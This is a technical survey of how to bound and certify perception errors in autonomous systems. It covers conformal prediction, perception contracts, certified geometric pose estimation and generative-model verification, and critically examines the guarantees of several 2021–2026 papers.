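A single bound for the whole drive has to be large enough for the places where the network does worst, so it is looser than necessary elsewhere. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the states into M regions, each with its own bound. A drive's score in a region is its largest error there. They limit the chance that an error exceeds the bound to α/M in each region, so the chance that at least one bound fails during the drive is at most the sum, α.

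Each additional region makes the requirement for every region stricter. With seven regions and α = 5%, each bound must hold in 99.3% of drives. With 1,500 calibration drives, each region's bound uses the 1,491st smallest score in that region, whereas a single bound would use the 1,426th smallest. Dividing the states into regions helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to outweigh the stricter requirement.

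Waite and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car simulation. They used 500 drives to choose the region boundaries and a separate 1,500 to calibrate the bounds. If they had used the same drives for both, the optimiser could have fitted the boundaries to chance features of those drives, and the bounds would have been too small.

A reachability check then uses the bounds, starting from the set of possible initial states. At each step, a program computes every output the network could produce within the bounds, every command the controller could issue in response, and every state that could follow. If the bounds hold throughout a drive, the true state always stays inside the computed sets. A drive therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying inside them, and the engineer can check whether they contain any unsafe state.

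The table gives the size of the largest set over 90 steps. The time-based method is an earlier form of conformal prediction whose bound varies with time instead of position.

| Error bounds | Largest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One bound for all positions | 0.939 |
| Time-based bounds | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

On the 1.8-unit track, the single bound left the car's position very uncertain. Dividing the track into seven equal regions gave most of the improvement, and optimising the boundaries nearly halved the remaining uncertainty. Using more regions did not always help, since five equal regions left an uncertainty of 0.520, compared with 0.230 for four. The calculation took about five times as long with seven optimised regions as with one, because a set that crosses a boundary must be followed separately on each side.

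Waite and colleagues trained the network on images with varied contrast and then added blur, which made the images out-of-distribution for the network. But the calibration images had the same blur as the test images. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can bound a network's errors in unfamiliar conditions once someone has recorded drives with known positions in those conditions. The controller also received the car's true velocity.

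*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two-dimensional regions and lets the permitted failure rate differ between regions. The bounds for seven regions held in 95.2% of 2,000 new mountain-car drives, against a target of 95%.

Their other system, again a small racing car with lidar, drove around a corner, where most of the large errors occurred. State-dependent bounds gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 m², only half a percent smaller than the 2.469 m² from the best time-based bounds, perhaps because every car reached the corner at roughly the same time. The state-dependent bounds held in 97.5% of the test drives, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bounds, and the guaranteed distance from the wall was about a centimetre larger. Geng and colleagues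 did not report a single global bound for the racing car.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which outputs a perception system may produce in each true state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write it as a function M that assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state x. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state of a given region and every environment of a given range, the actual output lies in M(x).
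- Correctness: the vehicle meets its safety requirement with any perception system whose outputs always lie in M(x).

If both conditions hold and the region contains every state the vehicle can reach, the vehicle is safe. The engineer has to know such a region before starting the proof, but it can be very rough.

Correctness depends only on the contract, the motion model and the controller, so a reachability program can prove it. Conformance depends on real images and the network, and Li and colleagues can only estimate it from samples. They fit the centre of M(x) by regression and choose its radius so that a given fraction of the sampled outputs falls inside. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality. If a fraction p̂ of n independent samples conforms, the true rate of conformance is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

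p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, n must be about 23,000.

The inequality applies to a contract fixed before the engineer drew the samples, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts. A strict guarantee would need a second set of samples not used for fitting. Even then, an average conformance of 99% would not meet the proof's assumption that perception conforms in every state and environment. The proof therefore shows only that the vehicle is safe if perception always conforms.

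Li and colleagues applied the method to a prototype system that lands an aircraft by camera, guiding it down a 3° slope from 2,300 m away to the touchdown area. The system estimates the aircraft's pose with neural networks and classical vision software. The lighting varied in intensity and direction. Their algorithm, DaRePC, refines the contract and the range of environments until it either proves a safe landing or finds a counterexample. It found a set of lighting conditions in which the landing met the requirement, given the contract, and others, such as a low sun, in which the landing could violate the requirement. An engineer couldn't have described the acceptable conditions with one upper and one lower limit on each lighting variable.

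They also found provably acceptable conditions for a simulated drone with a twelve-component state flying through a series of gates. The proof that DaRePC eventually finishes relies on another assumption, that the learned contract converges to the network's actual output as the range of environments shrinks to a single one. They could check this assumption only empirically.

A slope bound in position and heading does not account for changes in the light, which is its main weakness. Contracts address this, but the engineer has to list the environmental variables, so a contract that covers only the sun's direction and brightness gives no protection against fog or a dirty lens.

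### From the output back to the state

A vehicle on the road has no access to its true state, so it can't look up M(x). It has the network's output and needs a set of true values that could have led to it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a second network to supply this set. For each output, the second network gives the centre c and shape matrix C of an ellipsoid, and a true value y lies inside if |C(y − c)| is at most 1. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because a large enough one would always contain the true value.

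Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the miss rate for independent samples from the training distribution. The limit is the average training loss plus a small term and

12 (L/a) √(p/N)

where p is the number of parameters in the second network, N is the number of samples, L measures how sensitive the score is to the parameters, and a is a constant in the training loss. If L/a is 1, bringing this expression down to 0.1 takes 14,400 samples per parameter. For a network with thousands of parameters, the limit will rarely be informative. Split conformal prediction offers a cheaper guarantee for the same ellipsoids. An engineer can compute |C(y − c)| for 99 new samples and enlarge or shrink every ellipsoid by the 90th smallest value. The size of the network then doesn't matter.

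Sun and colleagues tested their contract on a real quadcopter, 36 cm across, that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. On test data, the ellipsoids failed to contain the pad's true position in less than 0.2% of cases. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed the quadcopter safely, but a baseline without them did not. The camera software located a printed marker by classical image processing, and most of the error occurred because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised. The test supports the use of error sets in control, but it did not involve a perception network or unfamiliar images.

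Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use sets of possible states to correct perception while a car is driving. For an output y, the set contains every state x for which M(x) includes y. If the contract conforms, this set always contains the true state. In practice they learn the set from data, and its conformance is again supported only empirically. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead.

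Miao and colleagues simulated cruise control in several kinds of weather and collected 45 scenarios in which the original perception system led to a safety violation. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected drives by 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to incomplete conformance of the learned sets, the condition that nobody had proved.

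### When the errors come from a different distribution

If conditions change after calibration, the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Let t be the total variation distance between the error distributions in calibration and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The error staying within the bound is one such event, so coverage can fall by at most t. For example, if t is 0.05, coverage of 90% in calibration remains at least 85% in use.

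An engineer who knows that t is at most 0.05 can compensate by aiming for 95% on the calibration data. With 99 errors, the required rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

| Largest possible shift t | Calibration target | Bound from 99 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90th smallest |
| 0.02 | 92% | 92nd smallest |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95th smallest |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99th smallest, the largest recorded |
| 0.10 | 100% | None |

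At t = 0.10, the required rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors. More data would not help, because the shift could make a tenth of all errors arbitrarily large. A finite bound would then have to hold in every remaining case, which no finite sample can establish. Once t exceeds 0.10, even a bound that never failed in the calibration conditions could hold less than 90% of the time after the shift. The only bound left is the trivial one from the network's output range.

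This method is a form of robust conformal prediction, in which the engineer specifies a family of possible distributions and chooses a bound that works for the worst of them. The family can also limit how much individual errors grow. If a film of dirt on the lens can change any output by at most 5 cm, adding 5 cm to the bound preserves its coverage. If this limit applies in all but 5% of cases, and nothing is known about the rest, the 95th smallest error plus 5 cm still gives 90% coverage.

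The distance t is hard to determine. Comparing the images doesn't help, because no night image is identical to a daytime image, so t between the two sets of images is practically 1 even if the network works equally well on both. The distance between the two error distributions may be much smaller, but measuring it requires true positions in the new conditions, and an engineer who had enough of those could recalibrate instead.

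An engineer can sometimes bound t beforehand. If at most 5% of drives will take place in fog and the rest will resemble the calibration drives, t is at most 0.05 whatever the fog does to the network. The 95th smallest error then covers at least 90% of all drives, but it might fail on every foggy one, so it guarantees nothing for someone driving in fog.

Small shifts can also add up over a drive. If the distribution for each of 100 independent frames shifts by 0.01, the distribution for the whole drive can shift by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. An engineer who calibrates on whole drives needs a limit on the whole-drive shift.

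### Reweighting for a known change

Sometimes only the frequency of familiar conditions changes. For example, a car might drive on wet roads more often than it did during calibration but make the same errors on them. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of errors for any given input stays the same. The engineer can correct for it by weighting each calibration error by the probability of its conditions in use divided by their probability in calibration.

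Suppose 20% of drives were wet when the engineer collected the data and 50% will be wet in use. A wet drive gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a dry drive gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the calibration set has 80 dry and 19 wet drives, their weights add up to 97.5, and a new wet drive brings the total to 100. The bound is now the smallest calibration error for which the weights of all calibration errors up to that size add up to at least 90.

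If the wet drives have the largest errors, the calibration errors above the bound can have a total weight of at most 7.5, the weight of three wet drives, so the bound is the fourth-largest wet error. Without weights, it would be the tenth-largest. The error on a new wet drive would exceed the tenth-largest of 19 wet errors half of the time. Since half of all drives are now wet, coverage would fall to 75%. The weighted bound restores it to 90%.

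Weighting can correct the proportions of conditions in the calibration set, but it can't extend a bound to new conditions. If only 1% of the original drives had been wet, a new wet drive would have a weight of 50. With one wet drive among the 99 recorded, the new drive would carry a third of the total weight, so the recorded errors could never reach 90% of it and the bound would be infinite. If snow never appeared in calibration, its weight would require dividing by zero. Weighting also requires the two probabilities, which are easy to estimate for wet and dry roads but very hard to estimate for whole images.

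### Adjusting the bound during use

Online conformal methods adjust the bound as they go and need no assumption about the distribution. After each prediction, the system learns the true value and checks whether it was in the error set. It then changes the permitted failure rate δₖ that it uses to compute the next set:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + η (0.10 − mₖ)

Here mₖ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the permitted rate adjusts. With η = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

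The long-run failure rate approaches 10% for any sequence of errors. If the permitted rate falls to zero or below, the set becomes unlimited and can't miss. If it rises to one or above, the set is empty and always misses. The permitted rate therefore stays between about 0 and 1. Adding up its changes from a starting value of 0.10 shows that the average failure rate over n steps differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01n), which is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000.

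However, the adjustment controls only the average failure rate over time. A car whose perception error stays within its bound for 900 frames and then exceeds it for 100 frames in a row inside a tunnel has a failure rate of 10%. The adjustment also begins only after the first errors beyond the bound, when the controller may already have acted on them.

A more basic obstacle for state estimation is that the true value rarely becomes available. A program that predicts where another car will be in two seconds can check its prediction two seconds later, but a car that estimates its own position from a camera usually never gets the true position to compare with its estimate. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) conclude in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* that online adaptation is generally incompatible with tracking a hidden state.

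### Regions around the filter's estimate

Weisman and colleagues, whose work appeared in September 2026, calibrate the filter's final estimate instead of the network's output. The estimate x̂ and its covariance P define an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with, say, 95% probability, but a persistent bias can make it far too small, as with the parked car. Their simplest method keeps the shape of the ellipsoid and corrects its size. On recorded trajectories with known states, it computes the squared distance

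(x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

and uses the conformal rank of these values as the new limit.

For a single state component, the standard 95% limit is 3.84, or 1.96 standard deviations. In the lane filter, which reports a standard deviation of 9 cm, this gives an interval of ±18 cm. If the calibrated limit is 16, or four standard deviations, the interval grows to ±36 cm. It still narrows and widens with the filter's reported covariance, so it can reflect when the estimates are better or worse. The correction leaves the filter's gain and estimate unchanged.

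A separate limit for each time step gives 95% coverage at that step. To cover an entire trajectory, Weisman and colleagues calibrate on the largest score in each recorded trajectory. They prove both guarantees for exchangeable trajectories, even if the filter's motion model is wrong. The table shows their simulation results for single time steps, with a permitted miss rate of 5%.

| Simulated system | Misses, filter's own region | Misses, calibrated ellipsoid | Relative size |
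|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise, one component | 4.96% | 4.92% | 1.01 |
| Nonlinear, wrong motion model, one component | 90.75% | 4.91% | 3.13 |
| Pendulum, extended Kalman filter | 14.11% | 4.58% | 1.36 |
| Pendulum, unscented Kalman filter | 62.11% | 5.14% | 3.17 |
| Lorenz system, which is chaotic | 41.52% | 4.16% | 7.27 |

When the filter's assumptions were correct, calibration made the regions almost no larger. When they were badly wrong, it restored the coverage but made the regions much larger, partly because each region had to be an ellipsoid centred on a poor estimate. Weisman and colleagues also trained networks to convert x̂ and P into regions of other shapes, and calibrated these in the same way. With the wrong motion model, learned intervals were only 1.30 times as wide as the filter's own and missed 4.97% of states. For the Lorenz system, regions built from several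 normal distributions were 1.78 times as large and missed 4.46%. Such regions can consist of separate pieces, so they could also represent a car that may be in either of two lanes.

None of these systems had a camera, and the calibration and test trajectories came from the same simulation. The method would also work with a learned virtual sensor, because it needs only the filter's output and the true states. If the recorded drives contain the network's typical biases, the regions will grow to include them. The regions aren't calibrated for a bias that first appears later, and Weisman and colleagues leave changes in operating conditions to future work. Their guarantee also extends only to the length of the recorded trajectories, so calibration on ten-minute drives gives no guarantee beyond ten minutes.

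### Sets of possible scenes

Some estimators have to describe a scene with facts, such as whether a shelf is clear or a door is open, instead of distances. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) obtain these facts from a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that answers questions about images. They compute the probability of each complete description of the scene from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". They then select the smallest set of descriptions whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value θ.

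In their example, a robot has to put milk into a fridge. The model gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and 95% that the bottom shelf is. Treating the two answers as independent gives four possible scenes:

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 57% |
| Blocked | Clear | 38% |
| Clear | Blocked | 3% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 2% |

For θ = 90%, the set contains the two most probable scenes. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so the robot can safely choose it. If it had considered only the most probable scene, it might have chosen the top shelf and knocked something over. The number of scenes doubles with each additional fact, so Azran and Keren's algorithm searches from the most probable scene outwards and skips impossible ones, such as those with one object in two places.

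The value θ refers to the probabilities that the model assigns, which may be wrong, so it does not guarantee coverage. With GPT-4.1 and θ = 90%, the set contained the true scene in 93% of images of stacked blocks, 81% of images of groceries on tables and 84% of images of household rooms. The single most probable scene was correct in only 79%, 29% and 52% of these images, respectively. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on the stacked blocks was only 44%, even though Azran and Keren had adjusted every model's probabilities on separate labelled data.

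Coverage can fall below θ because the probabilities for single facts are wrong or because errors are correlated. Suppose the model is wrong about each of two facts 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are right in 81% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 18%, and both are wrong in 1%. At θ = 95%, the set omits only the scene in which both answers are wrong. But if a single shadow causes both errors, they always occur together, and the omitted scene is the true one in 10% of cases. Coverage is then 90% instead of the expected 99%, and two of the three scenes in the set never occur.

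Azran and Keren measured this effect in a synthetic test. They took GPT-4.1's probabilities for real test images and added a simulated disturbance that reversed a whole group of them at once, up to 50% of the time. The estimator received the correct probability for each fact but still treated the facts as independent. At θ = 90%, the probability it assigned to its set differed from the true probability by at most 4.4 percentage points on average. The sets were up to 4.6 times as large as they would have been if the estimator had accounted for the correlation. They contained the actual scene in 84% to 98% of cases, while the single most probable scene was correct in as few as 3.8%.

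In this test, correlation mostly made the sets larger and reduced coverage only slightly. But the estimator's probabilities already allowed for the disturbance, which they wouldn't in practice. When an unfamiliar shadow falls across a real scene, the model may be 95% confident in several answers that are all wrong, and a set built from those probabilities would be small and exclude the truth. The test also changed only the probabilities, not the images, so it doesn't measure how strongly real models' errors are correlated.

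Azran and Keren name the calibration of θ against actual coverage as future work. An engineer could do this directly with split conformal prediction. For each of 99 labelled scenes, the engineer would record the total probability the search has collected when it reaches the true scene, then set θ to the 90th smallest value. Correlated errors in the labelled scenes would raise θ automatically. The resulting 90% coverage would apply to new scenes that are exchangeable with those 99, but a kitchen under unfamiliar lighting might not be exchangeable with them.

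## Certified bounds where the geometry of the scene is known

Calibrating an error set requires labelled images from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. An engineer who knows the exact shape and position of an object in the scene may not need them, because geometry gives the object's position in the image as a function of the camera's pose. The roadside post from the first example should appear 100 − 50x pixels left of the image centre. If software finds it at 80 pixels and is wrong by at most 2 pixels, x must lie between 0.36 and 0.44 m. This bound holds at every position and in any weather, provided the error stays within 2 pixels, which it would not if fog hid the post.

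One post gives one number, but a road sign or runway marking has many corners, so a single image of it can determine all six components of the camera's pose. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses such targets to derive a worst-case error for a trained network.

### A network computed from the target's shape

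Santa Cruz and colleagues consider a flat target made up of convex polygons with known corners. A slow-vehicle sign takes two polygons with nine corners in total, and a set of runway markings takes 19 polygons with 76 corners. They use the corners, the focal length and the image size to build a geometric generative model, which turns a camera pose into the black-and-white image that an ideal camera would take from that pose.

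The model first rotates and shifts each corner into the camera's frame and projects it onto the image, as in the pinhole formula. It then fills in the polygons pixel by pixel. For each edge of a polygon it computes a number c (a cross product) whose sign depends on which side of the edge the pixel lies. A pixel is inside when all these numbers have the same sign, which is true exactly when

|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ| = |c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ|

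For a triangle with values 3, 5 and 2, both sides equal 10 and the pixel is white. With 3, 5 and −2, the left side is 10 but the right side is 6, so the pixel stays black. The last stage merges the images of the separate polygons.

Neural networks can carry out all of these operations. An absolute value, for example, is max(c, 0) + max(−c, 0), the sum of two standard network units. The model therefore has the form of a neural network, but its weights come from the camera and the target instead of training. Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary graphics program would draw the same images. They use the network form because it makes each operation available in the later steps of the proof. At 640 by 480 pixels, the model draws the sign in 3.5 milliseconds and the runway markings in 31 milliseconds.

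A second network, the pose estimator, learns from these drawings. The training program picks a random pose, draws the target as seen from that pose, and adjusts the estimator to output the pose. Only the estimator runs on the vehicle.

### The worst-case pose error

To bound the estimator's error, Santa Cruz and colleagues draw the target from every pose on a regular grid with step η and record the largest error, ε. Between grid poses they rely on two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. L₁ applies to the image as a function of the pose, and L₂ to the estimator's output as a function of the image. The distance between two binary images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. They also assume that any two poses with the same image are at most δ apart. Their theorem states that the error at every pose in the region is at most

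(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

The reasoning is similar to that for the slope bound near training data. A grid pose lies within η of the true pose, so the two images differ by at most L₁η and the two outputs by at most L₁L₂η. Adding the error at the grid pose (at most ε) and the distance between the poses (at most η) gives η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε, and δ allows for poses that are indistinguishable in the image. A computer can draw as many labelled images as the engineer has time for, which is an advantage over ordinary training data.

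In one example, the grid has a step of 0.01 and about 4.7 million poses, L₁L₂ is 6.45, and ε is 0.84, apparently in metres and radians. Without δ, the bound is 0.01 × (6.45 + 1) + 0.84 ≈ 0.91. Nearly all of it comes from ε, the error at the grid poses. The time needed to draw the images still limits the method to small regions. A grid with 100 values for each of the six pose components would need 10¹² images, which would take more than a century to draw one after another at 3.5 milliseconds each.

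The proof has a gap, because L₁ can't be finite for a binary image. As the camera moves, the image stays the same until at least one pixel switches, and that jump can happen over an arbitrarily small movement, so no finite slope bounds it. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe this jumping behaviour but set L₁ to 1 without deriving it.

Counting pixels repairs the argument. Let m be the largest number of pixels that differ between the image from any pose and the image from its nearest grid pose. The error is then at most

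L₂√m + η + ε

This version doesn't need δ. If two distant grid poses give the same image, the estimator gives the same output for both, so it must be wrong by at least half the distance between them for at least one pose, and ε already includes that error.

The repaired bound is valid but can be far larger. If L₁ is 1, then L₂ is 6.45 in the example, and a single differing pixel adds 6.45 to the bound. The published figure of 0.91 therefore lacks a proof, but it has statistical support, because none of a million random test poses had an error above 0.85. That puts the rate of errors above 0.91 below about 3 in a million for clean drawings from poses chosen the same way.

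### Wrong pixels and clutter

A real image never exactly matches the one drawn from the known geometry. If at most n pixels are wrong, the Euclidean distance between the two images is at most √n, so Santa Cruz and colleagues add L₂√n to the bound. The wrong pixels can be anywhere, even clustered along one edge, so the bound suits cameras whose noise is not random.

However, small geometric errors use up this budget quickly. A square of 100 by 100 pixels drawn one pixel too far left differs from the correct drawing in 200 pixels, an L₂ distance of about 14. In the comparison with real 640-by-480-pixel images of the slow-vehicle sign, corners were off by up to about 3 pixels. At a lower resolution they were off by less than 1 pixel, but a coarser image also gives less information about the pose.

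Other objects in the scene would add far too many pixels to count as noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore divide the region of poses into cells and compute, for each cell, a mask containing every pixel the target could occupy from any pose in that cell. Blacking out everything outside the mask removes the clutter there. The estimator then outputs a pose, and the program draws the target from many nearby poses to find a drawing that matches the masked image. The method should return one pose if no clutter remains inside the correct mask. If a little remains, it may return several poses, at least one of them within the bound.

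The proof for this matching step has the same gap. It assumes that neighbouring grid poses give identical images, which would mean that every pose in the region gives the same image, since small steps connect them all. The matching has to tolerate the m pixels that can change between neighbours as well as the n wrong ones. More tolerance makes it easier for clutter to match the target.

The bound holds only if the target is flat and wholly in view, the camera is calibrated, and the camera's pose is inside the chosen region. A plain octagonal sign looks the same after a 45° turn, so the region must contain only one of these orientations. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the target, or a change of light over the whole image, falls outside the pixel budget. Glare on a road sign can therefore make this bound fail too, although the matching step might detect that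 no drawing fits.

### Synthetic tests and an event camera

On 10,000 synthetic images of runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 cm, the estimator had median errors of 12.8 cm in position and 2.5° in orientation, and its largest errors were 1.61 m and 17.8°. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared it with classical methods that match image features to the known shape and solve for the pose. One of the best had median errors of 2.3 cm and 0.9°, but it found no pose in about 11% of images, and its largest errors were 1.42 m and 23°. The certified estimator, like any network, always gave an answer. Its certified limits were 3.6% above the largest grid error for position and 28.6% above it for rotation, so they are roughly as large as the worst errors.

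The real-world test used an event camera, in which each pixel registers changes in brightness instead of recording full frames. Edges stand out in its data, which makes a binary image easier to produce. Software collected the events over 100-millisecond windows, averaged ten of the resulting frames, converted the average to black and white, and deleted small specks. The camera recorded 1,320 frames of the model runway among other objects, while a motion-capture system measured the true pose. The method removed the clutter and, in the twelve frames shown, kept the error within the certified limits. Santa Cruz and colleagues do not summarize the errors over all 1,320 frames.

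This test is weak evidence for the bound because its poses covered only 20 cm in each of two directions and 0.2 radians in one angle. A program that always output the centre of that region would be off by at most 10 cm in each direction and 0.1 radians in the angle. The test does show that the pipeline can process real data, at more than 200 estimates per second on a desktop graphics card.

### Computing every pose that fits the image

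*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses no trained estimator. It divides the possible poses into boxes and computes beforehand, for each box, every pixel that the target could turn white from any pose in that box. The calculations use sets instead of single numbers and round outwards at each step, so the result may include too many pixels but never too few.

When a real image arrives, the program discards every box whose possible pixels leave out more of the image's white pixels than the number allowed to be wrong. In the remaining boxes, it uses the positions of the target's corners to remove poses that don't fit. It returns the set of all remaining poses, which contains the true pose if the noise stays within its limit.

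This approach needs neither Lipschitz constant. It copes better with symmetry, because if two distant poses give the same image, both stay in the set. The set is larger but still contains the true pose, and a motion model might later rule out the other one. The engineer can include uncertainty about the focal length or the target's dimensions in the same calculation. However, Ladner and colleagues assume that noise never turns off pixels along the target's edges, so mud on a sign or a branch in front of it could cause the program to discard the true pose. They report tight pose sets on synthetic images and on noisy real ones.

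### Learned image generators as a stand-in for the camera

Most scenes contain more than a flat sign of known shape, so some researchers train a network to generate the camera's images and prove that a vehicle receiving those images is safe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network steers the aircraft using estimates of its sideways position and heading that it makes from a wing camera's images.

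They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 flight simulator images taken along 200 m of runway. One part of this network, the generator, produces images, and it improves as a second part learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator and the steering network are then joined into a single network with these four inputs. Existing tools can bound the output of such a network, but not the output of a network that takes arbitrary images as input.

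Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed every steering command that any generated image could cause, and then every cell the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10°, the aircraft also comes close to the centre within 16 seconds.

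These proofs cover the generator's images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that Katz and colleagues simplified these images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and replaced the first generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the ends of the full range produced images with visible faults.

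To measure what the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. If every real image were within a distance g of a generated one for the same state, the steering network's estimates for the two images would differ by at most L₂g, and the proof could include this margin. But they measured the distance only for the training images, which all show the same stretch of simulated runway. They left other weather and times of day for later work, so there is no bound on g for conditions such as a wet night.

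Waite and colleagues state some of the conditions explicitly. In their mountain car task, one network generates a clean image from the car's position, and others change its contrast or blur by a chosen amount. They proved that the car reaches its goal for every contrast setting from 0.3 to 2, every blur setting from 0 to 0.3, and combinations over narrower ranges. An engineer can compare these ranges with the conditions on site. Even for these tiny images, the proofs would have taken nearly eight years of computing time if the separate cases had been run one after another.

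They also proved that their racing car gets round a right-hand turn, using their model of the lidar's reflections and a network that filters those reflections out. Steering commands computed from that model can be off by the full steering range, so the proof gives little assurance about the real car.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present the most capable generator so far. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. They tested it on a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells.

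| Generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, grey images | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Adversarial, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Physical inputs, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe cells result mainly from the car's limited braking rather than from perception. Its maximum deceleration is 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time in about 31% of the starting conditions. Nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not reached after 550 hours on a graphics processor.

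The need for a proof also restricts the choice of perception network. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues verified a simple network with an average distance error of 38 cm. A larger network had an average error of 17 cm, but in ten hours of computing they could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simple one.

Akinwande and colleagues' generator matches unseen simulator images better than the adversarial generators do, with far fewer parameters. However, they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. A geometric model is easier to check against the real camera, because an engineer can measure the sign and the lens and count the wrong pixels. A learned generator can cover a whole road scene, but nobody has a comparable way to bound what it leaves out.

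### Checking a single output against the image

If an object's shape is known, a program can also check the network's output while the vehicle is moving. It computes where the object should appear if the network's pose is correct, and compares this with the sensor data. If the lane network outputs 0.43 m, the post should appear at 78.5 pixels. Software finds it at 80, which is within the tolerance of 2 pixels, so the output passes. If the network outputs 0.60 m instead, the post should appear at 70 pixels, and the program rejects the output. An output that passes can be wrong by at most 8 cm, since the tolerance and the software's error add up to 4 pixels, at 50 pixels per metre. The check doesn't depend on how the network arrived at its output, so it works however large or poorly understood the network is.

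An estimate can agree with the data and still be wrong. Suppose an identical post stands 1 m further left and passing traffic hides one of the two. A post seen at 80 pixels then fits x = 0.40 m if it is the first post and x = 1.40 m if it is the second. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) therefore requires two certificates. The certificate of observable correctness shows that the estimated pose fits the sensor data, and the certificate of non-degeneracy shows that the data are sufficient to determine the pose. If both hold, the estimated object matches the real one to within a set tolerance, because the true pose also fits the data and all poses that fit are close together.

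Symmetry and occlusion make the check unreliable because they violate the second condition. A mug with its handle out of view fits the data at any rotation. In the spacecraft tests, the pose that placed a nearby satellite at least 500 m away would fail the check, because the satellite would cover only a few pixels at that distance, but a mirrored pose of the nearly symmetric satellite might pass. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) compares each pose with the object's outline in the image and a cloud of measured 3D points. It has no certificate of non-degeneracy, so it offers no formal guarantee.

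*Part-wise Certified State Estimation of Articulated Objects from Passive Stereo* (Debonnet, Higuchi and colleagues, 2026) extends these checks to objects with hinges. Its main example is a cardboard carton with eleven hinges and 64 corners, which a robot folds in front of two cameras. Networks find the corners in both images, and a program adjusts the carton's pose and hinge angles to fit them. The program returns an angle for every flap, even one that is completely hidden.

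A detected corner passes if it meets two conditions. It must lie within 4 pixels of where the fitted model places it, and within 2 pixels of the line on which the camera geometry requires it to lie, given the same corner's position in the other image. An error along that line passes this second test but gives the wrong depth, so Debonnet and colleagues also compare the carton's size measured from the two images with its size in the fitted model, and allow a difference of up to 5%.

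A frame passes if the sizes agree and at least 12 corners pass in each image. A frame can meet these conditions even when one flap is hidden and its angle is a guess, so a per-part test requires enough passing corners on each part. In the real test recordings, the estimator misplaced 29 end panels by more than 10 mm. The whole-frame test accepted 12 of these, and the per-part test accepted none. With only 29 cases, the per-part test's true acceptance rate for such errors could still be as high as about 10%.

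The carton looks almost the same when turned end for end, so the corner tests can't reliably tell the two directions apart. Debonnet and colleagues know which way the carton lies in the workspace, and since it turns little between frames, they choose the direction closer to that in the neighbouring frame. When a flap is hidden, the program keeps the last angle that passed.

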